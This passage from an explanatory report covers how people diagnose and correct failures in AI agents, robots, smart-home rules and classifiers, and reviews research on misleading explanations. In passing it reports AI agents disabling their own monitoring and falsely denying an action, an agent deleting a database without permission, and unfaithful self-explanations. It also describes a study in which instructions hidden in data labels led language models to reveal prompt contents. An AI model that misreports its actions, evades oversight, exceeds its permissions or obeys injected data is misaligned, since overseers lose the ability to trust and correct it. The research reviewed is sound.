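AgentRx missed the exact failing step nearly two-thirds of the time on the open-ended tasks, which are probably the closest to what an office worker would give an agent. It can flag a late symptom instead of the cause. In one of these runs, an agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around the missing file. AgentRx instead flagged a safety block at step 51. This block did occur, but long after the run had gone wrong.

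### Whether office workers could use these tools

Neither tool has been tested with office workers, and both start too late for them. An office worker first has to notice that something is wrong, such as that the aquarium price is a guess, whereas the developers who used DiLLS already knew that each run had failed. Every run in the AgentRx test set was also a failure, so the experiments don't show how often AgentRx would wrongly report a failure in a successful run.

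AgentRx's output would also need rewriting for untrained operators, because somebody in accounts who reads "invalid tool call at step 14" can't change the agent's code as a developer could. A wrong answer from AgentRx could do more harm to a person who can't check it against the log.

Yet the office worker knows things the developer doesn't, such as which client they meant and whether a two-hour wait between trains is acceptable. In a third of the failed shop runs, the decisive problem was that the agent lacked information about what the customer wanted. A tool for untrained people could therefore leave out the types of failure and show the facts the agent relied on, with their sources, such as "Meeting date: 12 March, from your calendar." The user can check this in seconds without understanding the agent. The top layer of DiLLS might work similarly if it used the words of the original request,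 though someone would have to test that.

### The agent's account and the record of its actions

When a task ends, most users read little besides the agent's closing message. A language model generates that message too, and it can be wrong about what happened. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant ordering pizza and side dishes read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had falsely denied taking an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

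Agents sometimes report their own failures accurately. For example, Replit's coding agent reported that it had deleted a company's database without permission. But users can't tell an accurate account from a false one just by reading it, so they need something to compare it with.

An action record serves this purpose if the software that runs the agent's tools writes it, rather than the language model. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) used agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research centre in Illinois. Drawing on that work, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends recording every tool call, with its inputs and result, in a searchable form. It also says that an agent's statement that it has finished must not replace this record. This advice comes from practice rather than an experiment, but the pizza order shows why it is needed.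 Like a checkpoint, the record should be stored where the agent cannot reach it.

A record like this shows what the agent did but often not why. The agent can give a reason, but that is another explanation from a language model and also needs checking.

### From a wrong booking back to its cause

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to book a hotel near a client's office for the night before their meeting. The agent reports that the hotel is booked. The confirmation email shows a booking for 11 March, but the meeting is on 19 March. The record shows the following steps.

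| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the calendar for the client's name | Two meetings: 12 March (cancelled) and 19 March |
| 2 | Noted the meeting date as 12 March | Nothing, because this step used no tool |
| 3 | Searched for hotels for the night of 11 March | Eight hotels |
| 4 | Booked and paid for the nearest hotel | A confirmation for 11 March |
| 5 | Told the manager that the hotel was booked | Nothing |

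The manager can work backwards, asking whether each step was right given the information the agent had at the time. The payment in step 4 matches the search. The search in step 3 is right for a meeting on 12 March. The note in step 2 is wrong, because the calendar listed that meeting as cancelled. Step 1 returned the correct date along with the old one, so the failure is in step 2, where the agent misread the result.

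The same wrong booking could have had other causes. If nobody had marked the old meeting as cancelled, the agent would have read the calendar correctly, and the manager would need to correct the calendar. If both meetings were going ahead, the request would have been ambiguous, and the agent should have asked which one she meant. She can tell these cases apart only if the record includes what the calendar returned, because an entry saying "checked calendar" would fit all of them.

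The run failed at step 2 by Barke and colleagues' definition, because the agent never corrected the date. The manager could still have prevented the booking at any point before step 4. An approval request worded "Night of 11 March, before your meeting on 12 March" would have given her a good chance of noticing the error without opening the record.

### Why a completed command does not prove a repair

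The manager now tells the agent to move the booking to 18 March. The agent submits a form on the hotel's website, the site displays "Request received", and the agent reports that it has changed the date. The form was submitted successfully, but the hotel may be full that night, or the site may have made a second booking and kept the first.

To verify the repair, a person or a program has to check the booking itself. There should be one reservation, for 18 March, and one charge on the card. A program can fetch the reservation again after the change rather than rely on the reply to the form. It should then compare the reservation with the manager's instruction. If it used the agent's earlier note, which still gives the meeting date as 12 March, it could treat the correct booking as an error and change it back.

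Some repairs work at first and then fail. Wang and colleagues describe a German journalist whom Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused of crimes he had reported on. The claims stayed removed for only three days, so a check on the first day would have passed. Other actions cannot be repaired, even with a rollback. In another of their cases, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place.

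Moving the hotel booking leaves the misread date, 12 March, in the agent's notes. The agent may already have used that date to buy a train ticket or tell a colleague when the manager will be away, so the manager should search the record for every later step that relied on it. To prevent the same mistake next month, she would also have to change the agent's instructions.

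## Correcting a system's beliefs and changing its behaviour

To fix the problem permanently, the sales manager and the family with the cold house each have to find and change the fact or rule that caused the surprise.

A parent could start by asking "Why is the heating off?", which does not require the controller to detect a failure first.

### Asking why and why not

*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a tool that answers questions about why a computer program did or did not do something. Ko and Myers had watched novices and experts at work and found that people asked these two kinds of question when a program misbehaved. In their studies, 68% of the questions were about something that had not happened. An automation surprise can also be about something the system did or something it did not do.

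The Whyline was built for Alice, a system for making animated 3D worlds without typing code. One participant was making a Pac-Man game in which Pac should shrink when a ghost catches him. When the ghost touched Pac and he stayed the same size, she pressed a "why" button and chose "Why didn't Pac resize?" from a menu. The answer led her to a condition in her program that prevented Pac from shrinking after he ate the big dot, which he had just done. The program was right and she had misread the situation, so without the answer she might have searched for a bug that did not exist.

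The tool builds its menu from the program's instructions, so the menu contains only things that happened or could have happened. While the program runs, the tool records each change of value and the instruction responsible. Its answers leave out everything unrelated to the question. For a "why did" question, it starts from the latest occurrence and works backwards through the conditions and values that led to it. For a "why didn't" question, it finds the condition that blocked the instruction, then traces the values that made the condition false.

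The Whyline gives three types of answer, and a heating controller could give the same types if a parent asked, "Why didn't the heating come on at six?"

| Type of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| It did happen | The boiler started at six, but the radiator valves are closed. |
| It could never happen | No rule turns the heating on at weekends. |
| Something prevented it | The six o'clock rule does not run in away mode, which began when Sam's phone left. |

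Ko and Myers compared six debugging episodes that occurred both with and without the Whyline. On average, people found the error 7.8 times faster with it. In the longest episode, the search took 330 seconds without the tool and 38 seconds with it. People who had the tool also finished more of the game in 90 minutes, averaging 3.2 of its six parts instead of 2.25. However, only five people used the Whyline, the comparison group was four people from an earlier study, and the researchers improved the tool between sessions. The Whyline probably helps, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

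A later version for the programming language Java was tested more fairly. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers asked 20 developers to investigate two real faults in a 150,000-line program. All ten who used the Whyline solved the easier problem, compared with three of the ten who used a conventional debugger. Four solved the harder problem with the Whyline, and nobody did without it. Ko and Myers (2008) had already reported that on one task, novice programmers with the tool were twice as fast as experts without it.

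The Java version often led developers to the faulty part of the program without helping them understand what was wrong. It can trace what a program did but has no information about what the program was supposed to do. A heating controller that gives the explanation "because Sam's phone left" has the same limit, since only the family knows that this is a bad reason to turn off the heating.

People who don't program can use such questions too. In *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces*, Myers, Weitzman and colleagues added them to a word processor, where automatic features cause small surprises such as a capital letter that nobody typed. The user points to the letter, presses a key and picks a question. The answer names the feature responsible and opens the settings window with the relevant tick box outlined in red, so the user can turn the feature off immediately.

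The researchers gave six problems of this sort to 20 people with little or no experience of Microsoft Word. Those who could ask questions solved 93% of the problems, compared with 70% for the others. They were also faster, averaging 91 seconds instead of 138, but this difference was not quite significant. Although all the participants had used computers extensively, some were reluctant to press the help key. To help people with less experience, a question button needs to be easy to see.

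Designers have to plan for these questions because the software must record causes as events happen. In the word processor, this took about 10% more code. The record also has to last long enough for a parent who wakes at six to ask about 21.40 the night before. Myers and colleagues' program could not explain operations that were no longer in its history.

### A robot with the wrong facts

Sometimes a system's rules are sensible but its information is wrong. Model reconciliation means finding where a person's beliefs differ from a system's, explaining the difference, and correcting whichever beliefs are wrong. A robot's "beliefs" are entries in its software. Earlier methods often assumed that the robot already had a description of everything the person believed, but householders won't write one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*,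 by Britt Besch and colleagues, describes a system that works from the person's question instead.

The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm towards an object, and the robot offers to complete an action, such as grasping a mug. A surprise occurs when the robot does not offer an action the user expects. The software keeps a database of the types of object it can handle, a world model of the objects it has located nearby, and a list of actions with the conditions each one requires. The paper calls a difference between the user's beliefs and the robot's a "divergence". A divergence can concern an object or an action, and either general knowledge or the present scene, which gives four kinds. A fifth possibility is a false divergence, in which the user's question implies a disagreement that does not exist.

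| Kind of divergence | The user asks why the robot can't... | What the robot explains |
|---|---|---|
| General, about an object | Grasp the pineapple | It does not know this type of object |
| Specific, about an object | Grasp the purple mug | It has not located a purple mug here |
| General, about an action | Cut the apple | It has no training in cutting |
| Specific, about an action | Pour into the green mug | It has no record of holding a bottle |
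| False divergence | Grasp the apple | It can |

A language model picks out the action and object in the question. It then searches the robot's records in this order:

1. Look for the object in the database. If it is missing, the robot does not know that type of object.
2. Look for the action among those available now. If it is there, the divergence is false.
3. Look for the object in the world model. If it is missing, the robot has not located it.
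4. Look for the action among those blocked by an unmet condition. If it is there, report the condition. Otherwise, the robot has no training in that action.

Suppose the user wants to put a mug in the microwave. The door is open, but the world model lists it as closed, so the robot doesn't offer the action. The user asks why. The search finds both objects in the records, then finds that the action is blocked because it requires an open door. The robot says the microwave is closed, and the user replies, "But the microwave is open!" The language model matches this reply to the entry for the door, and the software changes "closed" to "open". The robot can now offer to put the mug in.

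Adding a missing object to the world model takes more work. A model that interprets images searches the camera's view for the object and may suggest moving the wheelchair to see it better. If this fails, the software adds the object anyway, and the user records its position by steering the arm to it.

Besch and colleagues tried this by voice on the real robot and then tested parts of it in simulation with 40 short situations, running each three times. The explanations were always correct when the robot had not located an object, and correct 79% of the time when an action had an unmet condition. The suggestions for moving the wheelchair were correct 78% of the time. Many of the wrong explanations came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, the kitchen cabinet had the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of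 such names raised the accuracy of explanations about unmet conditions from 79% to 92%.

These percentages average the judgements of one researcher and the language model that had produced the answers. The two judges agreed closely, but an independent judge would have been better. The experimenters also operated the robot themselves, so the tests don't show whether an untrained person would understand an explanation well enough to contradict it.

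The user can correct only what the robot believes about the present scene. Telling the robot that it can cut an apple doesn't give it that skill, and adding a new skill or type of object often requires an expert.

In some of the tests the user was mistaken, such as when they asked why the robot couldn't do something that it could. But the paper does not report what happens when a user's wrong correction replaces a true entry. If the microwave is closed and the user can't see the door properly from the wheelchair, overwriting the entry could make the robot push a mug of hot tea into the glass. The software can't always favour the camera over the user either, because the camera may have caused the original mistake. In a safer design, the robot might check the door again before accepting the correction, then approach slowly and stop on contact. If a wrong correction could injure somebody, the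 robot should probably not act until a second piece of evidence supports the correction.

### Rules that keep running

Correcting the entry for the microwave door solves a problem for the moment, but the family needs to change a rule that runs every time Sam leaves. Many smart homes use rules of the form "if this happens, then do that". People with no programming experience can create such rules in a graphical interface, on services such as IFTTT and Samsung SmartThings (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022, *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*).

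Even a short rule such as "If it is raining, close the skylight" can have two meanings. A system may respond to the start of rain, which is an event, or to the rain itself, which is a state. If it responds to the event, it closes the skylight when the rain starts and does nothing if somebody opens it an hour later. If it responds to the state, it closes the skylight again as soon as somebody opens it while it is still raining. People who expect one of these behaviours will find the other surprising.

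In the two user studies in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy*, people interpreted rules like this inconsistently and made errors when writing their own. Better wording may not be enough to prevent this. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* tested different words with 85 non-programmers, who tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But "when" may be no better than "if" at helping people tell events from states. Instead of relying on one word, an interface could describe what will happen: "Closes once, when rain starts. Stays open if you open it later."

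Other bugs can be just as hard to see in the text of a rule.

| Bug | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two events that must coincide | If I arrive home and the sun sets, turn on the porch light | The light almost never comes on |
| No rule for the opposite case | If the bedroom falls below 16 degrees, turn on the heater | The heater stays on all night |
| A loop | If the lamp turns on, turn it off. If the lamp turns off, turn it on | The lamp flashes |
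| A missing condition | If Sam's phone leaves, set the heating to away | The rest of the family gets cold |

Software can find the loop by following the rules, and it can reasonably treat a flashing lamp as unwanted. But it can't detect that the rule about Sam's phone is wrong, because the same rule would suit Sam if Sam lived alone.

*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, a tool that checks all of a person's rules together. It highlights possible problems and lets the person step through a simulation of what the rules would do. In an exploratory study with 15 users, it helped them find and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms.

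To propose a repair as well, software needs some information about what the person wanted. The family could mark last night in the controller's history as a time when the heating should have stayed on. The software could then try small changes to the rule and list the ones that would have kept the house warm. It might suggest never using away mode at night, or using it only if no other family phone is at home when Sam's leaves. The first change would also heat an empty house every night of a holiday. One example isn't enough to determine which rule the family wants, so someone has to choose.

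### Editing what a system has learned

A program that learned to sort email from examples has no rule for its owner to rewrite. The owner usually corrects it by moving a message to the right folder and hoping that it will learn the reason for the move. If a colleague's message about hockey goes into the sports folder, the program might learn to put everything from that colleague there.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, in which the system shows the reasons for its predictions and the user edits them directly. The test program looked like an email program and sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It displayed the words it used as evidence, and users could add or remove words or drag a bar to change how strongly a word counted.

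The program combines the evidence by multiplying:

*odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (first word's frequency in hockey ÷ its frequency in baseball) × (the same ratio for each other word)*

Suppose the two folders are the same size. A message contains "ice", which is four times as common in hockey messages, and "tiger", which is twice as common in baseball ones. The odds of hockey are 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, so the program puts the message under hockey with 67% confidence. A user who knows that the Tigers are a baseball team could drag the baseball bar for "tiger" upwards until the word is eight times as common there. The odds would fall to 4 × ⅛ = ½, and the message would move to baseball. The program makes this change by adding imaginary occurrences of "tiger" to the baseball folder. As real messages arrive, it increases the number of imaginary occurrences proportionally so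 that the correction doesn't gradually lose its effect.

The experiment's 77 participants had taken at most an introductory programming course. The program started with ten sorted messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty of them could label messages with the right folder and also see and edit the program's reasons, while the other 37 could only label messages. The table gives average results. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 1, and both messages wrongly put in a folder and messages missed lower the score.

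| | Could only label messages | Could also edit the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy with the program's short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy if it used every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People who could edit the reasons also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. Each of their corrections improved the program about twice as much when it used the short list. But the last row shows that labelling many messages can work better when the program can use every word, at least if labels are quick to provide. The editing tools may have distracted people from labelling, since three people who had them labelled nothing. Editing is most useful when examples are scarce, such as when somebody has just started a project and received few messages about it.

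The method requires a program whose reasons can be shown as a list of words. Kulesza and colleagues chose a simple type of classifier for this reason and left open whether the method would work with other types. A large neural network doesn't have a short list of weights that a user could sensibly adjust.

### Teaching a robot what to ignore

For a robot that acts directly on camera images, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, look for the reason by changing the scene. Their example is a home robot that crashes when its owner asks for a mug. The mug is glass, but the robot saw only ceramic and metal mugs in training. The owner can't easily tell whether the glass caused the problem, or the mug's position, or the coffee table. The method has four steps:

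1. The owner demonstrates the task once.
2. Software edits the scene, for example by changing the mug's material or colour, until the robot's own actions would match the demonstration. It chooses the edit that changes the fewest features.
3. The owner sees the failed attempt beside the successful one with a ceramic mug, and decides whether the material should matter.
4. If it should not, the software copies the demonstration with every material on its list and retrains the robot on the copies.

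The second step produces a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened if something had been different. As a formula, the software looks for:

*the fewest changed features such that |robot's action − demonstrated action| < ε at every step*

Here, ε is a small tolerance, because two successful attempts will rarely be identical.

The software can't answer the question in step 3 by itself, because the same failure can call for different corrections. An owner who thinks of the glass object as a mug wants the robot to fetch it, but another owner may think of it as a cup and want the robot to leave it alone.

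Peng and colleagues tested the method with people in three simulated environments, including one where an agent must find a key and unlock a door. They report that the counterfactuals helped people identify irrelevant features more accurately and reduced the number of demonstrations needed for retraining. The method assumes that designers have listed the features that might change and that software can edit them in an image. It therefore can't find a cause that nobody listed, such as a reflection on the floor.

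A user can also agree too quickly that a feature is irrelevant. Someone who says a mug's material doesn't matter is probably thinking about which mug they want, not how hard the robot should squeeze it. But the robot may need to grip glass and metal mugs differently, so it could ask a more specific question, such as "Should I pick up glass mugs the same way as metal ones?"

### Correcting a robot by voice

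Speaking is easier than demonstrating, especially for someone who cannot move their arms. Besch and colleagues cite a 2016 robot that helped people dress and accepted spoken corrections, but only from a limited vocabulary. Language models remove much of that restriction. Besch and colleagues also cite a 2025 workshop paper in which Moorman and colleagues propose letting a person interrupt a robot in ordinary speech, while a language model works out which facts the two disagree about. That paper sets out a concept, whereas the wheelchair robot carries out spoken corrections such as the one about the microwave.

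There is still little evidence that spoken corrections work when untrained people give them. The experimenters who spoke to the wheelchair robot knew what input its software needed. An untrained user might instead say "no, the other one" or "it's fine now", and the robot would have to infer which fact to change.

A robot has to work out how long a correction should last. "The microwave is open" is true until somebody closes the door. "Don't use that mug" might mean that the mug is dirty today or that it belongs to somebody else. The robot could repeat its interpretation before storing it: "I'll never use the blue mug. Is that right?" This takes a few seconds, but it lets the person catch a misunderstanding before it becomes a permanent rule.

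### Locating a fault and choosing a repair

Finding the cause of a surprise doesn't always lead to a good repair. A recent experiment measured diagnosis and repair separately, using ComfyUI, a program in which people generate images by connecting boxes. Each box loads an AI model or processes its output. The editor checks that a connection carries the right general type of data, but not that the two parts are compatible. For example, a decoder from one family of image models can corrupt the colours of another family's images without producing an error message.

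Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, used a language model to classify more than 10,000 reports and discussions about the program. They found 753 mismatches of this sort, about a third of which gave a wrong result with no error. They then built a checker that examines all the connections before the program generates the images. It identifies the conflicting boxes and, where possible, suggests a file or setting to change.

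Ten people with at least three months' experience with such tools each examined 12 diagrams, eight of which had a fault. They had the checker's report for half of them. For the other half, they had only the diagram, a description of what it should do, information about the model files, and the resulting image or error message.

| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Located the fault | 35.0% | 87.5% |
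| Located the fault and chose a valid repair | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Recognised that a working diagram had no fault | 95% | 100% |

Nobody did worse with the report on any of the main measures. With its help, people located 35 of the 40 faults but chose a valid repair for only 25. Das and colleagues' failure messages likewise had a clearer effect on identifying causes than on choosing solutions. An experienced user who knows that two parts conflict still has to decide which one to replace, and the choice depends on the picture they want.

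The participants also chose repairs from a menu and never carried them out, so the 62.5% doesn't include mistakes they might have made while doing the repairs. People new to the program might find the report itself hard to understand. In everyday use, the checker would miss some faults. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt 108 failures from users' reports, the checker detected 72, but only 8 of the 20 that produced no error. It raised no false alarms on 765 working diagrams, so a warning is much more informative than a clean result.

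### Previewing, testing and reversing a change

Even a valid repair can have side effects. Kulesza and colleagues expected that some users would make the email program worse, so they tried to make the effects of each change visible. While a user was typing a word to add, the program showed how many messages contained it. After each change, arrows showed where the program's confidence had risen or fallen, and a grey background marked messages that had switched folders. Users could undo any number of changes to the words. The experiment tested these features together with the editable reasons, so it didn't measure how much each one helped.

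A heating controller could preview a rule by replaying recent evenings. Suppose the family chooses the second suggested repair, so that the heating goes into away mode when Sam's phone leaves, but only if no other family phone is at home at that moment. The wrong results are in bold.

| Evening | What happened | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Sam went to work and everybody else stayed in | **Away** | Heating on |
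| Wednesday | Both parents went out, Sam last, and a grandparent looked after the children | **Away** | **Away** |
| Saturday | Sam went out and the rest of the family followed ten minutes later | Away | **Heating on** |

The new rule fixes Monday's problem, but on Saturday it would have heated an empty house, which the old rule avoided. It checks for other phones only at the moment Sam's leaves, so it responds to an event when it should track a state. The family could instead use away mode for as long as no family phone is at home. That would fix Saturday but not Wednesday, because the grandparent's phone isn't registered with the controller. They would have to add that phone, install a motion sensor or turn off away mode before going out.

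A replay can cover only situations in the record. If no phone has run out of battery at home in the past month, the replay won't show what happens when one does. The family could add such cases by hand, or the manufacturer could supply a list of common ones. The controller could also run the new rule for a week without letting it control the boiler, and report each time the new rule would have acted differently from the old one.

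The owner should test a robot's new behaviour physically as well as in simulation, because a simulation may leave out the property that matters, such as how slippery a wet glass mug is. The first attempt should be slow and use something unbreakable. If the owner has told the robot to treat all mugs alike, testing one plastic mug is not enough, because the correction also applies to glass and metal mugs.

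A change is reversible only if the system keeps the earlier version. This is easy for a rule, which takes up one line. For a robot that learns by retraining, it means saving a copy of the whole network before retraining, since there is usually no simple way to remove a single lesson afterwards.

People also need to see that a correction has had an effect. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the device didn't seem to respond to it. If the heating can't respond at once, perhaps because the boiler is restarting, the screen could show "Rule changed. Radiators should be warm in about 20 minutes."

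In a shared home, one person's fix can cause an automation surprise for someone else. If Sam changes the away rule and tells nobody, the other parent may later find the heating on in an empty house and assume the controller is broken. The screen could show who changed the rule and when, along with the old and new versions and a button to restore the old one.

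## When an explanation is wrong

The family could change the right rule only because the controller's explanation was correct. If the screen had given the six o'clock schedule as the cause, they would have edited that instead, and the house would have been cold again after Sam's next night shift.

### Faithful, plausible and incomplete explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how a system reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people or matches how they would reason. A faithful explanation can contain a false statement. Suppose a controller turns the heating off because it has wrongly registered the house as empty. "Heating off because the house is empty" is faithful, and a parent standing in the kitchen can see that it is false. "Heating off to save gas overnight" sounds just as reasonable, but it would lead the parent to look for an energy-saving setting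 that had nothing to do with the decision.

A true explanation can also mislead if it leaves something out. A parent who reads "Heating off because away mode is on" may switch the mode off and think the problem is solved, without learning that Sam's phone will switch it on again.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested the effect of such omissions. They built a program that predicted whether defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. It used race and gender, which law students had said it should ignore. The researchers then wrote simpler rules that made nearly the same predictions without mentioning either. This is possible because other facts, such as a postcode, can partly stand in for race. They showed 41 law students one version each and asked whether they would trust the program enough to use it.

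| Rules the students saw | Match with the program's predictions | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The program's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates included | 98.9% | 10% |
| All four left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Race and gender left out, jail terms and missed court dates included | 98.2% | 88% |

The last version is wrong as well as incomplete, because the program did not use jail terms or missed court dates at all. The third row is therefore a better test of omission alone. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is very large. These students knew the law well and had read a warning that the rules showed only correlations, so a householder is even less likely to notice what an explanation leaves out.

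Language models make plausible explanations easy to produce. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful, partly because the model generates them in the same way as any other text, without access to the process behind the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a way to test this. Researchers find which concepts in a question most affect the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the same ones.

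*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, these explanations helped other models predict what the model that gave them would do. But some were badly misleading. In one scenario, four men would die if the model did nothing and four women would die if it acted. It did nothing, saying that the numbers were equal and that it avoided taking active measures. The paper cites this explanation as unfaithful. Anyone who believed it would also expect the model to do nothing if the men and women were swapped.

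### Language models that explain an electricity agent

A language model can also explain the decisions of a separate program. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studied an agent that estimated German electricity demand every hour and raised, lowered or held generation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini, which newer models have since overtaken, then explained each action in one sentence. The researchers used three triggers and proposed a failure mode for each.

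| Trigger | Proposed failure mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand readings 600 megawatts too high for ten hours | Perception: the explanation repeats the agent's wrong belief | None of 30 explanations flagged a problem |
| An action in the wrong direction, described as the agent's deliberate choice | Judgement: the explanation defends the action instead of assessing it | The models justified 80% to 95% of the actions |
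| Instructions hidden in the text label attached to a reading | Trust boundary: the model treats data as instructions | All three models revealed information from their prompts; other attacks had mixed results |

The 80% to 95% figure comes from 20 cases per model. In each case, the agent had moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, although its own calculations favoured the other direction. GPT-4o and Claude each justified 16 of these actions, and Gemini justified 19. The figure is therefore the share of selected wrong actions that a model justified, not the share of all explanations that were false.

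Raval and colleagues asked the models why the agent had chosen the action, so a model that supplied a reason had followed its instructions. They did not try asking whether the action was justified, and they had no record of how they picked the 20 cases. For false readings, they tested only one size of error, less than 1% of the grid's capacity, and gave the models no second reading to compare with the false one. They suggest supplying a second reading and asking the model to compare the agent's action with the next-best option, but they tested neither remedy.

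The study had no human participants, so it does not show that operators are misled. Evidence of that has to come from experiments in which people decide whether to accept an answer.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Overreliance means following a system's action, advice or explanation when it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured it in 308 American adults who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had groups of 25 high school graduates judge AI answers to problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

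| Experiment | What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
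| | Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In both experiments, an explanation in favour of the answer made people accept more right answers and also more wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers was only 4 or 5 percentage points. In the exam experiment, each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues' larger experiment is better evidence. (They chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why people accepted wrong answers so often even without an explanation.)

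Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this well, because people accepted wrong answers equally often with or without the text. Overall accuracy was also the same, 60.4%, for people who saw the text and people who saw arguments for and against.

Showing more of a system's workings can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people also saw the separate estimate from each source. When the two estimates agreed, seeing them made people follow the system's advice more, although the researchers had set the system to be right 75% of the time whether or not the estimates agreed. Relying on agreement was reasonable, because it is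 often a good sign outside the experiment, but it didn't work here. When the estimates disagreed, seeing them made no difference to people's decisions.

Written explanations may be especially likely to mislead inexperienced people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants first chose correctly and then saw a wrong AI suggestion with a written explanation. Those without AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, against 36.9% for those with it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the public answered wrongly 75.5% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. Written reasoning increased overreliance, but highlighting the relevant passage had no notable effect.

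### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

A highlighted passage takes less effort to check than a paragraph of argument. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against doing the task themselves or accepting the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

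In five experiments, 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference, because people could solve the maze about as easily as check the route. In mazes 50 squares wide, finding the exit was hard but following the highlighted route was fairly easy, and people who were shown the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because people had to trace each step on the maze. In a small exploratory test, the software changed the route's colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people accepted a wrong exit. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead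 of one cent.

Every mistake in the maze explanations was visible in the explanation itself, which isn't true of most real explanations. A language model can write a wrong explanation with no obvious error in it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often with these explanations than with consistent explanations or no explanation.

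An explanation also adds little if people can already check the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The justifications did not improve accuracy, though the sample is too small to show that they reduce it.

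People who notice a wrong explanation may reject a system that is working well. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), 232 people took simulated rides in a driverless car. The car drove the same way throughout, but mistakes in its explanations lowered people's ratings of its driving. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that their average confidence in the driving fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 2.84 at the highest level of error. A passenger who grabs the wheel because of a wrong explanation could make a harmless error dangerous.

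### How the remedies performed

Linking an answer to its evidence is one of the best-supported remedies. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and increased acceptance of right ones by 6. But people opened links for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and most of the benefit disappeared when the answer also included a written explanation. Designers should probably show the evidence first and keep the explanation short. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, so these results don't apply to invented sources.

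Zhu and colleagues also tested ways of rewriting a model's justifications, using other language models as judges. Adding results from an outside fact-check helped the judges separate right answers from wrong ones, as did pointing out conflicts between several attempts at the same maths problem. Wording that expressed the model's confidence more accurately did not help. These results still need to be tested with people.

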